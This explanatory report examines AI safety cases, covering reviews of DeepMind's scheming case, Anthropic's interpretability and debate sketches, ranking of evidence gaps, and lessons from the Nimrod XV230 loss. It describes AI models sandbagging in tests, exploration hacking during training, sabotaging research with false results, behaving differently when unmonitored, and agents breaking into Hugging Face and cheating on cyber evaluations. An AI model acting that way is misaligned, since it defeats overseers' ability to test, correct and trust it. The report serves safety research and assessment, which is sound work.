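The agreements at OpenAI suggest further requirements. Reviewers of a claim about scheming need earlier versions of the model and its raw reasoning, since its final answers may not show signs of scheming. They need to be able to talk to people the developer didn't choose. They also need permission to tell readers what they couldn't see, and a way to reach someone with the authority to act on their findings.

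### When to send a case back

Barrett and colleagues saw many of the main problems on their first reading. They say that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case then and asked for the system description and risk analysis before continuing.

A reviewer can still test the finished branches of an incomplete case, so a blank alone is not enough reason to send it back. The case should go back when the missing part prevents the reviewer from judging the rest and only the developer can supply it. Examples include a missing definition of "severe harm" and a claim about "internal deployment" that doesn't say who will use the model. A missing experiment is usually not a reason to return the case if the writer has marked the claim it would support as not yet argued.

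A case should also go back to its developer if one unanswered doubt would defeat every branch of the argument. In DeepMind's safety case, that doubt is sandbagging. Until DeepMind answers it, reviewers could waste a month checking the comparison with human employees.

The reviewers should do the first reading separately and quickly, and send their requests within days. While the developer answers, they can do their own analysis of how harm might arise. Barrett and colleagues found that this kind of analysis helped them understand the case better.

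### Telling whether a review changed anything

Barrett and colleagues think their review showed the value of outside scrutiny. They cite the problems it found and the improvements it could lead to, not changes that DeepMind made. The timing also limited what the review could achieve. It is dated April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind published the case, which DeepMind expected to hold for only four months. If the case did support a deployment, the review came too late to influence it. Even a three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left only one month to act on its findings.

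The summer pilot at OpenAI was more likely to lead to changes, because the reviewers examined a system in use and reported directly to the people who ran it. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards and that the findings helped strengthen them. But CNA reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review, so outsiders can't easily tell which improvements it would have made anyway.

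Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable for a flaw that an attacker could exploit. But the public may then hear about the problem and the repair together, so the reviewers should record the state of the system before the repair.

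To show what a review changes, a developer can write down beforehand the decision it would make at that point, the probability it assigns to the top-level claim, and the fixes it has already planned. After the review, it records what it changed in response to each finding, whether the claim, the system or the decision, or why it rejected the finding. The reviewers then test the fixes themselves.

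Many findings will lead only to clearer wording, which is useful if the old wording would have misled the board. But if the developer rejects or postpones every finding that would require more than rewording, the board has no reason to be more confident than it was before the review.

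## Turning gaps into research and safeguards

A thorough review can reveal more gaps than a developer can close before the decision. The developer then has to choose which ones to work on and what to do about the rest.

### Five responses to a gap

The parent's case for the treehouse has no evidence about the trunk because the tree surgeon can't come until Thursday. The parent could gather evidence by waiting for the surgeon, or add a safeguard, such as posts that would hold the platform up if the trunk gave way. They could narrow the permitted use to one small child at a time. They could set an expiry date and a trigger for review by letting the children up now and bringing everyone down on Thursday, or sooner if the tree creaks. Or they could stop and keep the children on the ground.

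Evidence about the trunk supports the existing claim without changing it. Adding posts as a safeguard makes the trunk matter less, but the parent then has to show that the posts will hold. Narrowing the use replaces the top-level claim with one that is easier to support. An expiry date or trigger leaves the gap open but limits how long anyone relies on the claim, so it helps only if somebody is watching and can still reverse the decision. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Arthur Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively take an open-source model offline, because other people can copy it and pass it on. A developer planning an open-source release therefore has to deal with the gap first.

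A trigger can be specific when the developer runs the model itself. In a 2024 sketch by Anthropic, a hypothetical developer watches a model's internal activity for signs of deception or harmful plans. If the signs appear more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

### Which gap to work on first

A gap deserves attention if the top-level claim depends heavily on it, closing it could change the decision, and the work is cheap and quick enough to be worth doing.

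The board that put the chance of danger at 2% will release its model with safeguards if that chance is between about 0.4% and 3.5%, and delay if it is higher. The model will write code inside the company, and the safety case has two branches, either of which would be enough on its own. The board meets in six weeks. Everything in this table is invented, and the gains are in the same units as before, when releasing with safeguards was worth 3.

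| Invented gap | What depends on it | Chance of danger after a bad or a good result | Staff-weeks to close | Gain from closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human scores on one test are noisy | Part of one branch | 2.4% or 1.9% | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody knows whether reviewers read the code they approve | One branch | 6% or 1% | 2 | 1.0 |
| The model may have held back in testing | Both branches | 11% or 1% | 4 | 1.5 |
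| Nobody can read the model's aims from its internal activity | Both branches | 100% or 0% | 100 | 6.8, but too late |

The noisy scores are the easiest gap to close, but closing it would not change the board's decision here, because the board would release with safeguards at either 2.4% or 1.9%.

Checking whether the model is holding back is worth the most. The staff could train a copy of the model on worked solutions to the test tasks. Goemans and colleagues suggest this as a way to bring out hidden ability, although it can fail if the solutions suit the model badly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad result, after which the board would delay, which is worth 0. After a good result, the board would release with safeguards, which is worth 5. The average is then 4.5, a gain of 1.5 over deciding now. For the check on reviewers, the chance of a bad result is 20% and the average is 4.

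If the staff have only three weeks left to work, they should check the reviewers, which also gives more gain per week. They should then rank the list again. The two gains overlap because a bad result from either investigation would be enough to make the board delay.

Reading the model's aims would settle the question, but not in six weeks. It belongs in a research plan for later models.

Safeguards can go in the same ranking. At a 2% chance of danger, the expected harm from releasing with the existing safeguards is 4. If adding a second reviewer for every code change halved that harm, the gain would be 2 before counting the reviewer's pay. That is more than either investigation offers, even though it would teach nobody anything about the model. But it is hard to know whether the harm would halve, because if the first reviewer approves code without reading it, the second may do the same.

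### The cyberattack template

Several published sketches ended with a list of further research to do. In the main example in Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template, the model must not enable a technical person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure as capably as a low-level professional hacker. The evidence comes from exercises in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system.

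To judge the risk of a real attack from an exercise, the developer has to know which score would make a difference to a real attacker. That requires knowing how real attackers would score without help, and volunteers in a study may not have an attacker's motives or constraints. The team concluded that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data of this kind, and called for evaluations that match specific risk models.

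It also called for a systematic way to answer and rank defeaters, a fuller account of how AI could make attacks more frequent or carry them out alone, probabilities for individual claims, and ways to cope with never knowing whether the list of dangers is complete.

In 2025, the Arcadia Impact team acted on the requests for probabilities and ranking, but it invented the confidence levels, so the template's claims were no better supported than before.

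In 2024 the template described threats from AI acting alone as speculative, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Evaluations also remain a problem. In the same month, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes it harder to infer an ability from a score.

### Anthropic's sketches

Anthropic's 2024 safety case sketches concern a model that might be able to sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to keep it safe. Anthropic thought that none of the sketches fully succeeded, and published them to get feedback and set research priorities. It reasoned that a problem that is hard to solve in one sketch will probably be hard under whatever strategy a developer ends up using.

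One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The hypothetical developer breaks the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often match recognisable ideas, and monitors those linked to deception and harmful plans. To check for sandbagging, the developer adjusts features tied to whether the model treats a statement as true. The developer can then compare the model's performance when it acts as though it is sure nobody is monitoring it with its performance when it acts as though it is sure it is being tested. A much better score when the model acts as though it is unmonitored suggests that it was holding back.

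This argument needs evidence that nobody had in 2024. The features would have to activate whenever a deliberately misaligned model misbehaves, and the developer would have to repeat the whole search if later training changed what those features represented. The deliberately misaligned models would also have to resemble models that might become misaligned by accident.

Anthropic turned another gap into a rule for the developer to follow during training. If training rewards a model for keeping a worrying feature inactive, the feature stops being a useful warning, so the developer must never train against measurements that its safety case will need. A developer that first thought of this when writing the final document would be too late to follow the rule.

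Interpretability has since reached real training runs through Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI. But when DeepMind checked Gemini 3 Pro for sandbagging, its evidence still depended heavily on the model's written reasoning being accurate.

Another of Anthropic's sketches is based on incentives, meaning what training rewards a model for doing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) developed an argument of this kind in detail in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

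### The debate sketch

The hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. During training, two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human judge, or a model imitating one, decides which is right. If honest answers earn the most reward, the agent should learn to be honest.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues couldn't claim that this would remove every dishonest answer, so they designed a setting in which a few such answers would do little harm. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They exclude questions that involve value judgements and keep training the agent for as long as it is in use.

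The reset matters because sabotage probably takes several bad actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being bad, and that ruining a project takes ten bad actions. The chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. If bad actions could build up over twenty runs, the chance would be above 99%. The sketch's defeaters therefore include the possibility that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating.

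Other gaps needed research. A dishonest debater might win with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The sketch relied on a method for preventing this that wasn't made public until a month later, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other gives each a probability. The method gives useful answers only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the result. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues didn't know how to support that condition and left its evidence box blank. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) offered a simpler method, but it works for exactly the same class of problems, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

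The agent might also avoid certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. The sketch depends on preventing this, but its authors said they knew very little about how serious the problem was. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI asked for experiments on models deliberately trained to do it. *Exploration Hacking* reported such experiments in April 2026, on models with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Monitors that read the models' written reasoning could catch them doing it. It is still unknown whether the behaviour arises without deliberate training.

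Publishing the sketch also let critics add to it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who are honest and follow the rules can still disclose information they shouldn't.

### A fictional company that changed its decision

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial in which an invented company, RobotCorp, tried to build on someone else's incomplete safety case. RobotCorp's robots work alongside people in places such as car factories, and its chief executive wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write software faster. Harm from the resulting code must cost less than $10 million, and the risk of injury must be very low. Four people, supported by two others, spent 12 weeks playing the safety experts and the decision-maker.

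They first tried to reuse DeepMind's scheming case, but it assumed DeepMind's oversight, which customers don't receive with the model. Barrett's earlier review had assumed a $1 billion threshold for severe harm, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Serious defeaters also remained unanswered.

More tests of the model would not have solved most of this, so the team changed the plan. It narrowed the use from the whole company to a coding agent for product developers. It added monitoring of the code and changes to help the robots cope if harmful code got through. It limited the claim to three months, and any new version of the model had to pass a fresh check before merging code.

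The team also changed the decision. Nobody could yet justify deployment, so the chief executive instead had to decide whether to pay for better controls and more evidence, which might support deployment later. The team had used all five responses, if postponing deployment counts as stopping.

The redesign changed the ranking of the gaps. Doubts about whether the model lacked dangerous abilities would have been fatal to DeepMind's argument, but they mattered less once RobotCorp relied mainly on controls. The possibility that the AI could act faster than people could respond was still rated highly severe. When a branch met a serious objection, the team could stop working on it and try another design, which saved effort.

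RobotCorp could not close some of the gaps itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply each model with a safety case that states the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer has to do. Makers of safety-critical components in other industries already do this.

The trial shows that working through a safety case can change a design and a decision on paper. RobotCorp had no customers to lose and did not actually have to pay for its controls, and the team had little evidence that the controls would work. The people who judged the method had also helped develop it.

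### Whether the safety case caused the research

Much of the research on these lists was already under way. Researchers proposed AI debate in 2018 and described obfuscated arguments in 2020. In April 2025, a month before the debate sketch came out, AISI, four of whose researchers wrote the sketch, named debate among the methods it wanted to fund. In its agenda, AISI describes the open problems as "not novel to the safety case sketch" but credits the sketch with clarifying what researchers need to solve and what they can assume.

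Existing research also shapes the lists. AISI explains that many of the alignment questions in its later funding agenda are about debate because its own teams and collaborators had focused on it. A sketch of a different method would have produced a different list.

Better evidence supports the smaller claim that writing a sketch changes priorities and helps people divide the work. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say that writing theirs gave them research ideas and formed the basis of the alignment section of AISI's agenda. In a discussion of the agenda, a team member wrote that the exercise had made exploration hacking look like a larger share of the problem than before. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes splitting a broad claim into problems that people can work on in parallel. For example, one group can look for ways to detect exploration hacking while another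 designs debates on the assumption that the first will succeed.

These accounts come from people who chose the method and might have noticed the same things without it. The Arcadia team's work has the clearest link to an earlier safety case, since it used the cyberattack template as its raw material. But that research was about how to assess safety cases, which doesn't directly make a model safer.

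At RobotCorp, the changes came partly from tracing how harm could arise, which engineers also do without writing a safety case. A fairer test would be to give two teams the same system and the same amount of time, ask one for a safety case and the other for an ordinary risk analysis, and compare what each changed. A developer can run a simpler version by writing down its research plan before starting the safety case, then recording which items it added, dropped or moved.

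### Work that could also show danger

Even if a safety case did produce a list of research topics, Greenblatt would value a topic less if it could only help show that a system is safe.

In the invented table, better human scores would do little except tidy up the safety case. The check on reviewers, however, could reveal a problem that anyone can understand. Staff could plant faults in the code, count how many the reviewers approve, and find that they approve most of them. Monitoring a model's features could also produce evidence of danger. Anthropic notes that catching a model misbehaving would let developers warn others that certain ways of training tend to cause severe misalignment.

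Greenblatt accepts that it may be reasonable for a company to use a safety case to target its own safety work. This use doesn't depend on a rival or a regulator responding, but the company has to be willing to act on a bad result. For example, a safety case may leave open whether the model held back in testing. If staff can't name anything they would do differently on learning that it did, that gap should be the lowest priority, however much of the argument depends on it.

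## Recognising and preventing false confidence

A board can't act on a gap if it doesn't know about it or wrongly thinks somebody has closed it. Both problems affected the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

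### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team, which was BAE's customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

According to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, and both include H73, a fire started by a hot-air duct that ran close to fuel. For many of the open hazards, BAE had offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

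At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the customer and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The documents could have corrected this impression, but the project team did not read them carefully and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading them at all. Haddon-Cave later recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

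The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

XV230 caught fire just after refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct. The crew could not get to that part of the aircraft, which had no automatic fire extinguishing system. He thought a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

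The Haddon-Cave inquiry worked on Ministry of Defence premises with some of the ministry's staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, considers its independence beyond doubt because of what it concluded and whom it named. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts full responsibility and apologises for failings in how the company applied its own procedures.

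### Whether the gaps or the concealment did the damage

Marking H73 as open was accurate, since nobody had properly assessed it. A customer who saw that entry could have asked for an assessment or changed how crews used the aircraft in the meantime. BAE made both responses less likely by hiding how much work was unfinished.

But concealment doesn't explain everything. When the project team assessed the outstanding hazards, it knew that BAE had not closed H73. The team then closed H73 with a wrong answer, so even an honest list of open hazards would no longer have included it.

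The Nimrod safety case also contained false statements. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, lists several in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. The safety case stated that a system would detect and put out a fire in the affected area, but the area had no such system. It stated that crews used the duct only to start the engines, but the duct also routinely supplied extra air conditioning throughout the flight. It also relied on insulation that had gaps and was missing altogether in places.

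False statements in a safety case do more damage than leaving the entry blank. The Military Aviation Authority warns that the false claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about the fire.

The Nimrod safety case was therefore incomplete in 2004, and by 2005 it looked complete but had failed. Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have pointed out that the duct was in use during flight. None of them had helped write the case, and few knew it existed. Full access to it was available only from one computer terminal at a BAE site.

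### Why authors overlook problems

Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, so they had little reason to check it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and discount the rest. An engineer who is asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is. She thinks the engineer should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave similarly criticised military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies.

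Authors can also start a safety case too late. The Military Aviation Authority summarises a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about the "apologetic safety case". If engineers discover a problem after they have finished a design, changing it may be too expensive or politically awkward, so they collect whatever evidence is available and argue that the problem doesn't matter. An AI developer that writes its first safety argument a week before a release is in a similar position.

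William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in real safety arguments and compiled a list of common fallacies, including circular reasoning and the omission of important evidence. The Nimrod case has examples of both. People who believed from the start that the aircraft was safe used that belief as a reason not to look closely at the evidence for it.

The authors also left out the aircraft's maintenance record. They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling, a joint between pipes, at one in a million flying hours. According to the Military Aviation Authority, there were 30 such leaks in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 26 leaks a year would require 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. The mismatch is smaller if the estimate was for a single coupling, but the Authority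 still calls the estimate far too optimistic.

The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed because the aircraft had changed. BAE's predecessor, British Aerospace, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Flights before 1989 gave no evidence about whether that equipment could spill fuel onto a hot duct. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it counts months of safe use before a model had internet access as evidence that the model is safe with it.

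### Whether writing a case helps or harms thinking

Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, says that thinking about safety cases improved his judgement and that he now understands better how to reduce the risks of AI. He expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Greenblatt, however, expects writing them to bias researchers towards arguing for safety.

Clymer's example is a fault too rare to show up in testing but common enough to appear in use. Suppose a model turns hostile in one conversation in 100,000. A developer that tests it in 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a million conversations with users would produce around ten hostile ones. Clymer worries that such a model might repeat to other copies of itself the argument that turned it hostile, until they were all hostile. He concluded that developers may need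 to use a variety of AI models whose faults are unlikely to coincide. He says few people are working on this, and that he wouldn't be either if he hadn't been thinking about safety cases.

Clymer and Greenblatt may both be right, because they are describing people in different situations. Clymer was writing about what a convincing argument would require, and no release depended on his finding one, so he could count it as progress to discover that an argument didn't work. Greenblatt is worried about employees whose company wants to release a model. The Nimrod case was written under conditions closer to those, since the aircraft was already flying missions and the customer expected to hear that it was safe.

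Neither claim has much evidence, since Greenblatt is making a prediction and Clymer is describing his own experience. Someone who has spent months on a method is also likely to feel that it taught them something, and can't easily tell what they would have learned by spending that time on an ordinary list of dangers.

They disagree less about what companies should publish. Clymer thinks writing a safety case for publication is currently more work than it is worth, and that reporting observed risks is more useful for now. A company could accept both views by having researchers draft safety cases to find problems, then publishing a report of those problems. But this would remove the pressure of having to make its argument in public.

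### Why readers believe too much

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were often much longer than necessary, partly to justify the consultants' invoices and partly to give them what he called a "thud factor". A thick document seems to show careful work. But if people write as much about dangerous systems as about safe ones, length is not evidence of safety. Length also makes problems harder to find. Haddon-Cave complained that authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.

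Diagrams can have the same effect. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long, and warned of a "false comfort in complexity". The Military Aviation Authority repeats Kelly's warning that a colourful diagram full of links can make both authors and readers overconfident. Kelly gives the example of a box containing the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated", with the hazard log cited as evidence. Readers have to consult the log to check that claim, and in the Nimrod's case they would have found 40% of its entries open.

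AI makes safety cases much easier to produce. Writing a good one used to take so much work that a finished safety case was evidence its authors understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that this may no longer hold, because an AI system can generate a coherent document without anybody understanding the subject. Companies are also under pressure to decide faster, which leaves people less time to notice when that understanding is missing.

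Coherence is weak evidence, since an author can achieve it by leaving out whatever doesn't fit. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call this "pathological coherence". To detect it, they suggest asking whether the authors have excluded awkward facts, smoothed over disagreements between experts, or admitted doubts without letting them affect the conclusion. DeepMind's scheming case, which has ten unresolved doubts, arguably has the last problem.

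Another of their questions is whether the argument works only because its authors drew a narrow boundary around the system. Narrowing the use of a system is often a sensible response to a gap. If a developer writes a safety case for a coding tool without internet access and then releases only that version, the narrow boundary is accurate. It becomes misleading if the developer's staff connect the tool to the internet anyway.

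### What a misled reader loses

The hypothetical board from earlier thought its model had a 2% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it with safeguards was worth 3. A partial case that exposed a gap for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones raised the value of the board's decision to 4.72, because the board could delay whenever the case exposed a gap.

Now suppose the board takes "no gap found" as proof that the model is safe and drops the safeguards. Out of 1,000 such models, the staff find no gap in 788, of which 4 are dangerous. Each release brings in 10, and each dangerous one does harm valued at 1,000. The total is 7,880 − 4,000 = 3,880, an average of 3.88 across the 1,000 models. The mistake lowers that average by 0.84, but the board still does better than it would have without a safety case, because the staff caught 16 of the 20 dangerous models.

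The result is very different if the search is also weak. Suppose the staff find a gap in only 30% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. They then find no gap in 896 of the 1,000 models, 14 of which are dangerous. If the board releases all 896 without safeguards, the total is 8,960 − 14,000 = −5,040, or −5.04 per model. A careful board would keep the safeguards and get 3.47 per model.

| | Good search | Weak search |
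|---|---|---|
| No safety case | 3 | 3 |
| Partial case, careful board | 4.72 | 3.47 |
| Partial case, board that takes "no gap found" as proof | 3.88 | −5.04 |

Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to the misled board, because that board draws the wrong conclusion from what it sees. With the weak search, a careful board gains only 0.47 from the safety case, while a misled one loses 8.04. The case is therefore worth writing only if the board has less than about a 5.5% chance of misreading it. With the good search, the board gains something even if it is certain to misread the case.

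If a board is certain to be misled and one harmless model in five raises a false alarm, the board does better with a safety case than without one only if the staff find a gap in more than about 76% of dangerous models.

The board can easily avoid the worst result by deciding, before it reads the safety case, that the case will not be a reason to drop the safeguards. It can work out in advance that neither search can lower the chance of danger below about 0.4%, the level below which dropping them would make sense. If it keeps to that decision, a misled board will act just as a careful one would. The rule would become a burden only if a later and much better case could justify a release without safeguards.

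### Whether safety cases work

Nobody knows how often boards in real companies misread safety cases, or whether writing one prevents more accidents than it causes. Buhl and colleagues report that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK and that most practitioners consider them effective, but say that empirical evidence is hard to produce.

One difficulty in judging whether safety cases prevent disasters is that disasters are rare. If an industry has one every 20 years on average and introducing safety cases halves that rate, its chance of getting through the next 20 years without a disaster rises from about 37% to about 61%. The industry could easily avoid a disaster for 20 years without safety cases, or have one despite introducing them.

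Other things also change around the time safety cases are introduced. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain introduced regulations requiring safety cases for offshore installations. Any later improvement could have come from the regulations, or from operators who had seen the disaster and fixed their own platforms.

Inquiries show much about how safety cases fail but little about how often, because they follow accidents and miss the cases where someone prevented one by noticing a hazard while writing a report. Still, the same problems recur. Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies relied too much on consultants, and that auditors followed the paperwork without checking what happened in practice. One witness from the railway inspectorate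 called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective".

After the Nimrod inquiry, telling people about the mistakes in safety cases was apparently not enough to prevent more. The Military Aviation Authority's audits found that people developing safety cases poorly understood how to make a robust one and what to use it for. The Authority says that they all too often store safety evidence together without linking it to an argument.

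Haddon-Cave knew all this about failed safety cases and still called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. His opinion is informed, but we can't infer from it how often people use them properly.

In AI, neither the outside review of DeepMind's scheming safety case nor the trial at the fictional robotics company had a comparison group. Researchers could measure how safety cases affect readers without waiting for a disaster. They could take a safety case with a known flaw and give board members either a short version or one padded with accurate but irrelevant detail. If those who read the padded version were more confident that the system was safe, the padding would have misled them. A third group could get a version that lists the open gaps on the first page, to test whether this reduces false confidence.

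### Remedies and their limits

A safety case should list on its first page the open gaps that could do the most harm. The first page of the Nimrod safety case could have included the sentence "Nobody has properly assessed H73, in which leaking fuel could reach a duct at about 400 degrees," which would have been hard to miss there.

The percentage of hazards still open is less useful alone because authors can change it without closing any gaps. If 60 hazards are closed and 40 are open, splitting each closed hazard into two lowers the open share from 40% to 25%. Authors should therefore list the worst gaps, and also list every gap closed since the last version with the reason for closing it. The list of closed gaps matters because H73 would have disappeared from the list of worst gaps when the project team called it tolerable. Neither list can include a danger that nobody has thought of.

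People who operate the system should help write and check the case. Haddon-Cave recommended this for the armed forces, along with shorter documents that the services would write themselves. At an AI company, these people would include the engineers who approve AI-written code, since they know how carefully they read it. But operators can get used to a problem. Haddon-Cave describes a long history of fuel leaks on the Nimrod that alarmed nobody.

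A counter-case can correct some of the authors' bias by making it somebody's job to argue that the system is unsafe. Kelly points out that challenging a safety case takes its own skills, and that organisations pay more attention to whether people can write one than to whether others can challenge it. A critic who knows the system only from the document may also believe the document's false statements. Someone writing a counter-case from the Nimrod documents could have attacked the reasoning about fire suppression without discovering that there was no suppression system.

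Readers can also treat the omission of a needed claim as unfavourable evidence. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous and that their developers omit such a claim 80% of the time, because they have bad news or have avoided looking for it, while developers of harmless models omit it 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 models, 16 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones would lack the claim. The omission would therefore raise the chance of danger from 2% to about 25%, and the board should delay.

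This depends on developers of harmless models rarely leaving the claim out. If they leave it out 60% of the time, perhaps because of secrecy or a lack of staff, the chance rises only to about 2.6%, and releasing with safeguards is still the best choice. An omission is most informative when the developer could easily have provided the evidence. For example, a company that reports nine tests from a standard set of ten should expect questions about the tenth.

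The board also has to treat an admitted gap more leniently than a hidden one. If it penalises authors as much for writing "we haven't tested this" as for leaving the subject out, they will learn to leave it out. An admitted gap still doesn't support the claim, but the board can trust the authors a little more on everything else.

### Testing what the decision-maker understands

None of these remedies would have helped with the QinetiQ representatives who signed off documents they had not read. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers show what they understand before they decide, by writing a personal understanding statement. The statement is structured as a small safety case, whose top-level claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision.

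Four smaller claims support it, covering the safety argument, the system, the decision and how the decision is framed. Without the claim about framing, someone could know all about a model and its safeguards and still not ask whether the company needs to release the model now.

For each claim, the decision-maker has to be able to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how a change would affect it, challenge it, and say how to revise it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests tests of these abilities, such as having the decision-maker defend the case without help from an AI system or find the mistake in plausible but flawed AI-generated reasoning.

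Nobody can check every detail of a large safety case, so in the statement the decision-maker separates what they understand directly from what they take on trust. They have to give a reason for trusting someone else's understanding. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. A board member may not need to know how the software for a sandbagging test works. But if they don't know why passing the test is evidence that a model isn't deliberately underperforming, they need to find out, give a good reason for trusting someone who does know, or refuse to decide.

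The statement also records any unease about the case. The decision-maker investigates it and, if it persists, adds it to the defeaters. This gives people a respectable way to raise a vague feeling that a document is too neat.

The method's developers wrote tests for the fictional robotics company but did not take them, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. However, preparing the statements forced team members to admit that they still didn't understand parts of a safety case they had worked on.

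It will be harder in a large company, where a chief executive might rely on a chief technology officer, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The team leaves open how the chief executive could show that such a chain deserves trust. The Nimrod project team had a chain of this kind. It relied on BAE and QinetiQ, and had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without enough supervision.

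An examiner who relies on the document for the answers will also miss its factual errors. Somebody who had studied the Nimrod safety case thoroughly could have explained how the aircraft would detect and put out a fire near the duct. They would have had to ask a mechanic or look inside the aircraft to find out that it couldn't.

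## Deciding what to do when the argument has failed

The legitimacy worry is that a board can read a safety case correctly, see that the argument has failed, and still release the system and publish the document. The release then looks justified to users, staff and regulators, who assume that the document led to the decision. This differs from false confidence, where the board believes a safety case that it shouldn't.

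Suppose the parent learns that the sandbags held 10 kg each and lets the children into the treehouse anyway. A neighbour asks whether it is safe, and the parent hands her a folder containing the claims, the tree surgeon's letter and a photograph of the sandbags. The parent isn't misled, but the neighbour lets her son climb, when without the folder she would have kept him on the ground.

Testing what the decision-maker understands, which could have helped with the Nimrod, would do nothing here because the parent would pass.

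### What a failed argument leaves behind

A failed safety case doesn't show that a system is dangerous, so a board may still have good reasons to release it. The hypothetical board put the chance of danger at 2% before it read anything, and a full safety case lowered that to about 0.11%. Once the argument fails, the board can no longer use the 0.11% estimate, and its new estimate depends on what went wrong.

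If the fault was a bug in a scoring script, and the bug was equally likely whether or not the model was dangerous, the board's estimate of the chance of danger returns to 2%. The estimate should be higher if reviewers found that the model held back during tests. Suppose they would catch this in 20% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would catch 4 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 20 of the 980 harmless ones, so a model caught holding back would have about a 17% chance of being dangerous.

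At 17% the board should delay. At 2% its best choice is to release the model with safeguards, as it was before anyone wrote a safety case. At 0.11% it would have dropped the safeguards, so the failure means it has to restore them.

A board that releases at 2% is relying on its own rough estimate and the safeguards, and it can defend that decision openly. If it announces that the model "has a safety case", it is claiming support from an argument it knows has failed.

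### Signs that the release came first

Outsiders rarely know what a board believed, but they can look for signs that it fitted the argument to a decision it had already made.

One sign that a failed argument has changed only the paperwork is that the developer narrows the claim after a bad result but leaves the release the same.

A developer can also weaken the standard after a model fails. If a model fails the earlier test, which catches three-quarters of scheming models, the developer could try a second test with the same catch rate, then a third, and report whichever one the model passes. If the tests miss schemers independently, 58% of schemers will pass at least one of the three. A reported pass is then less than twice as likely from a non-scheming model as from a schemer, rather than four times as likely, and it lowers a 3% chance of scheming to 1.8% instead of 0.77%.

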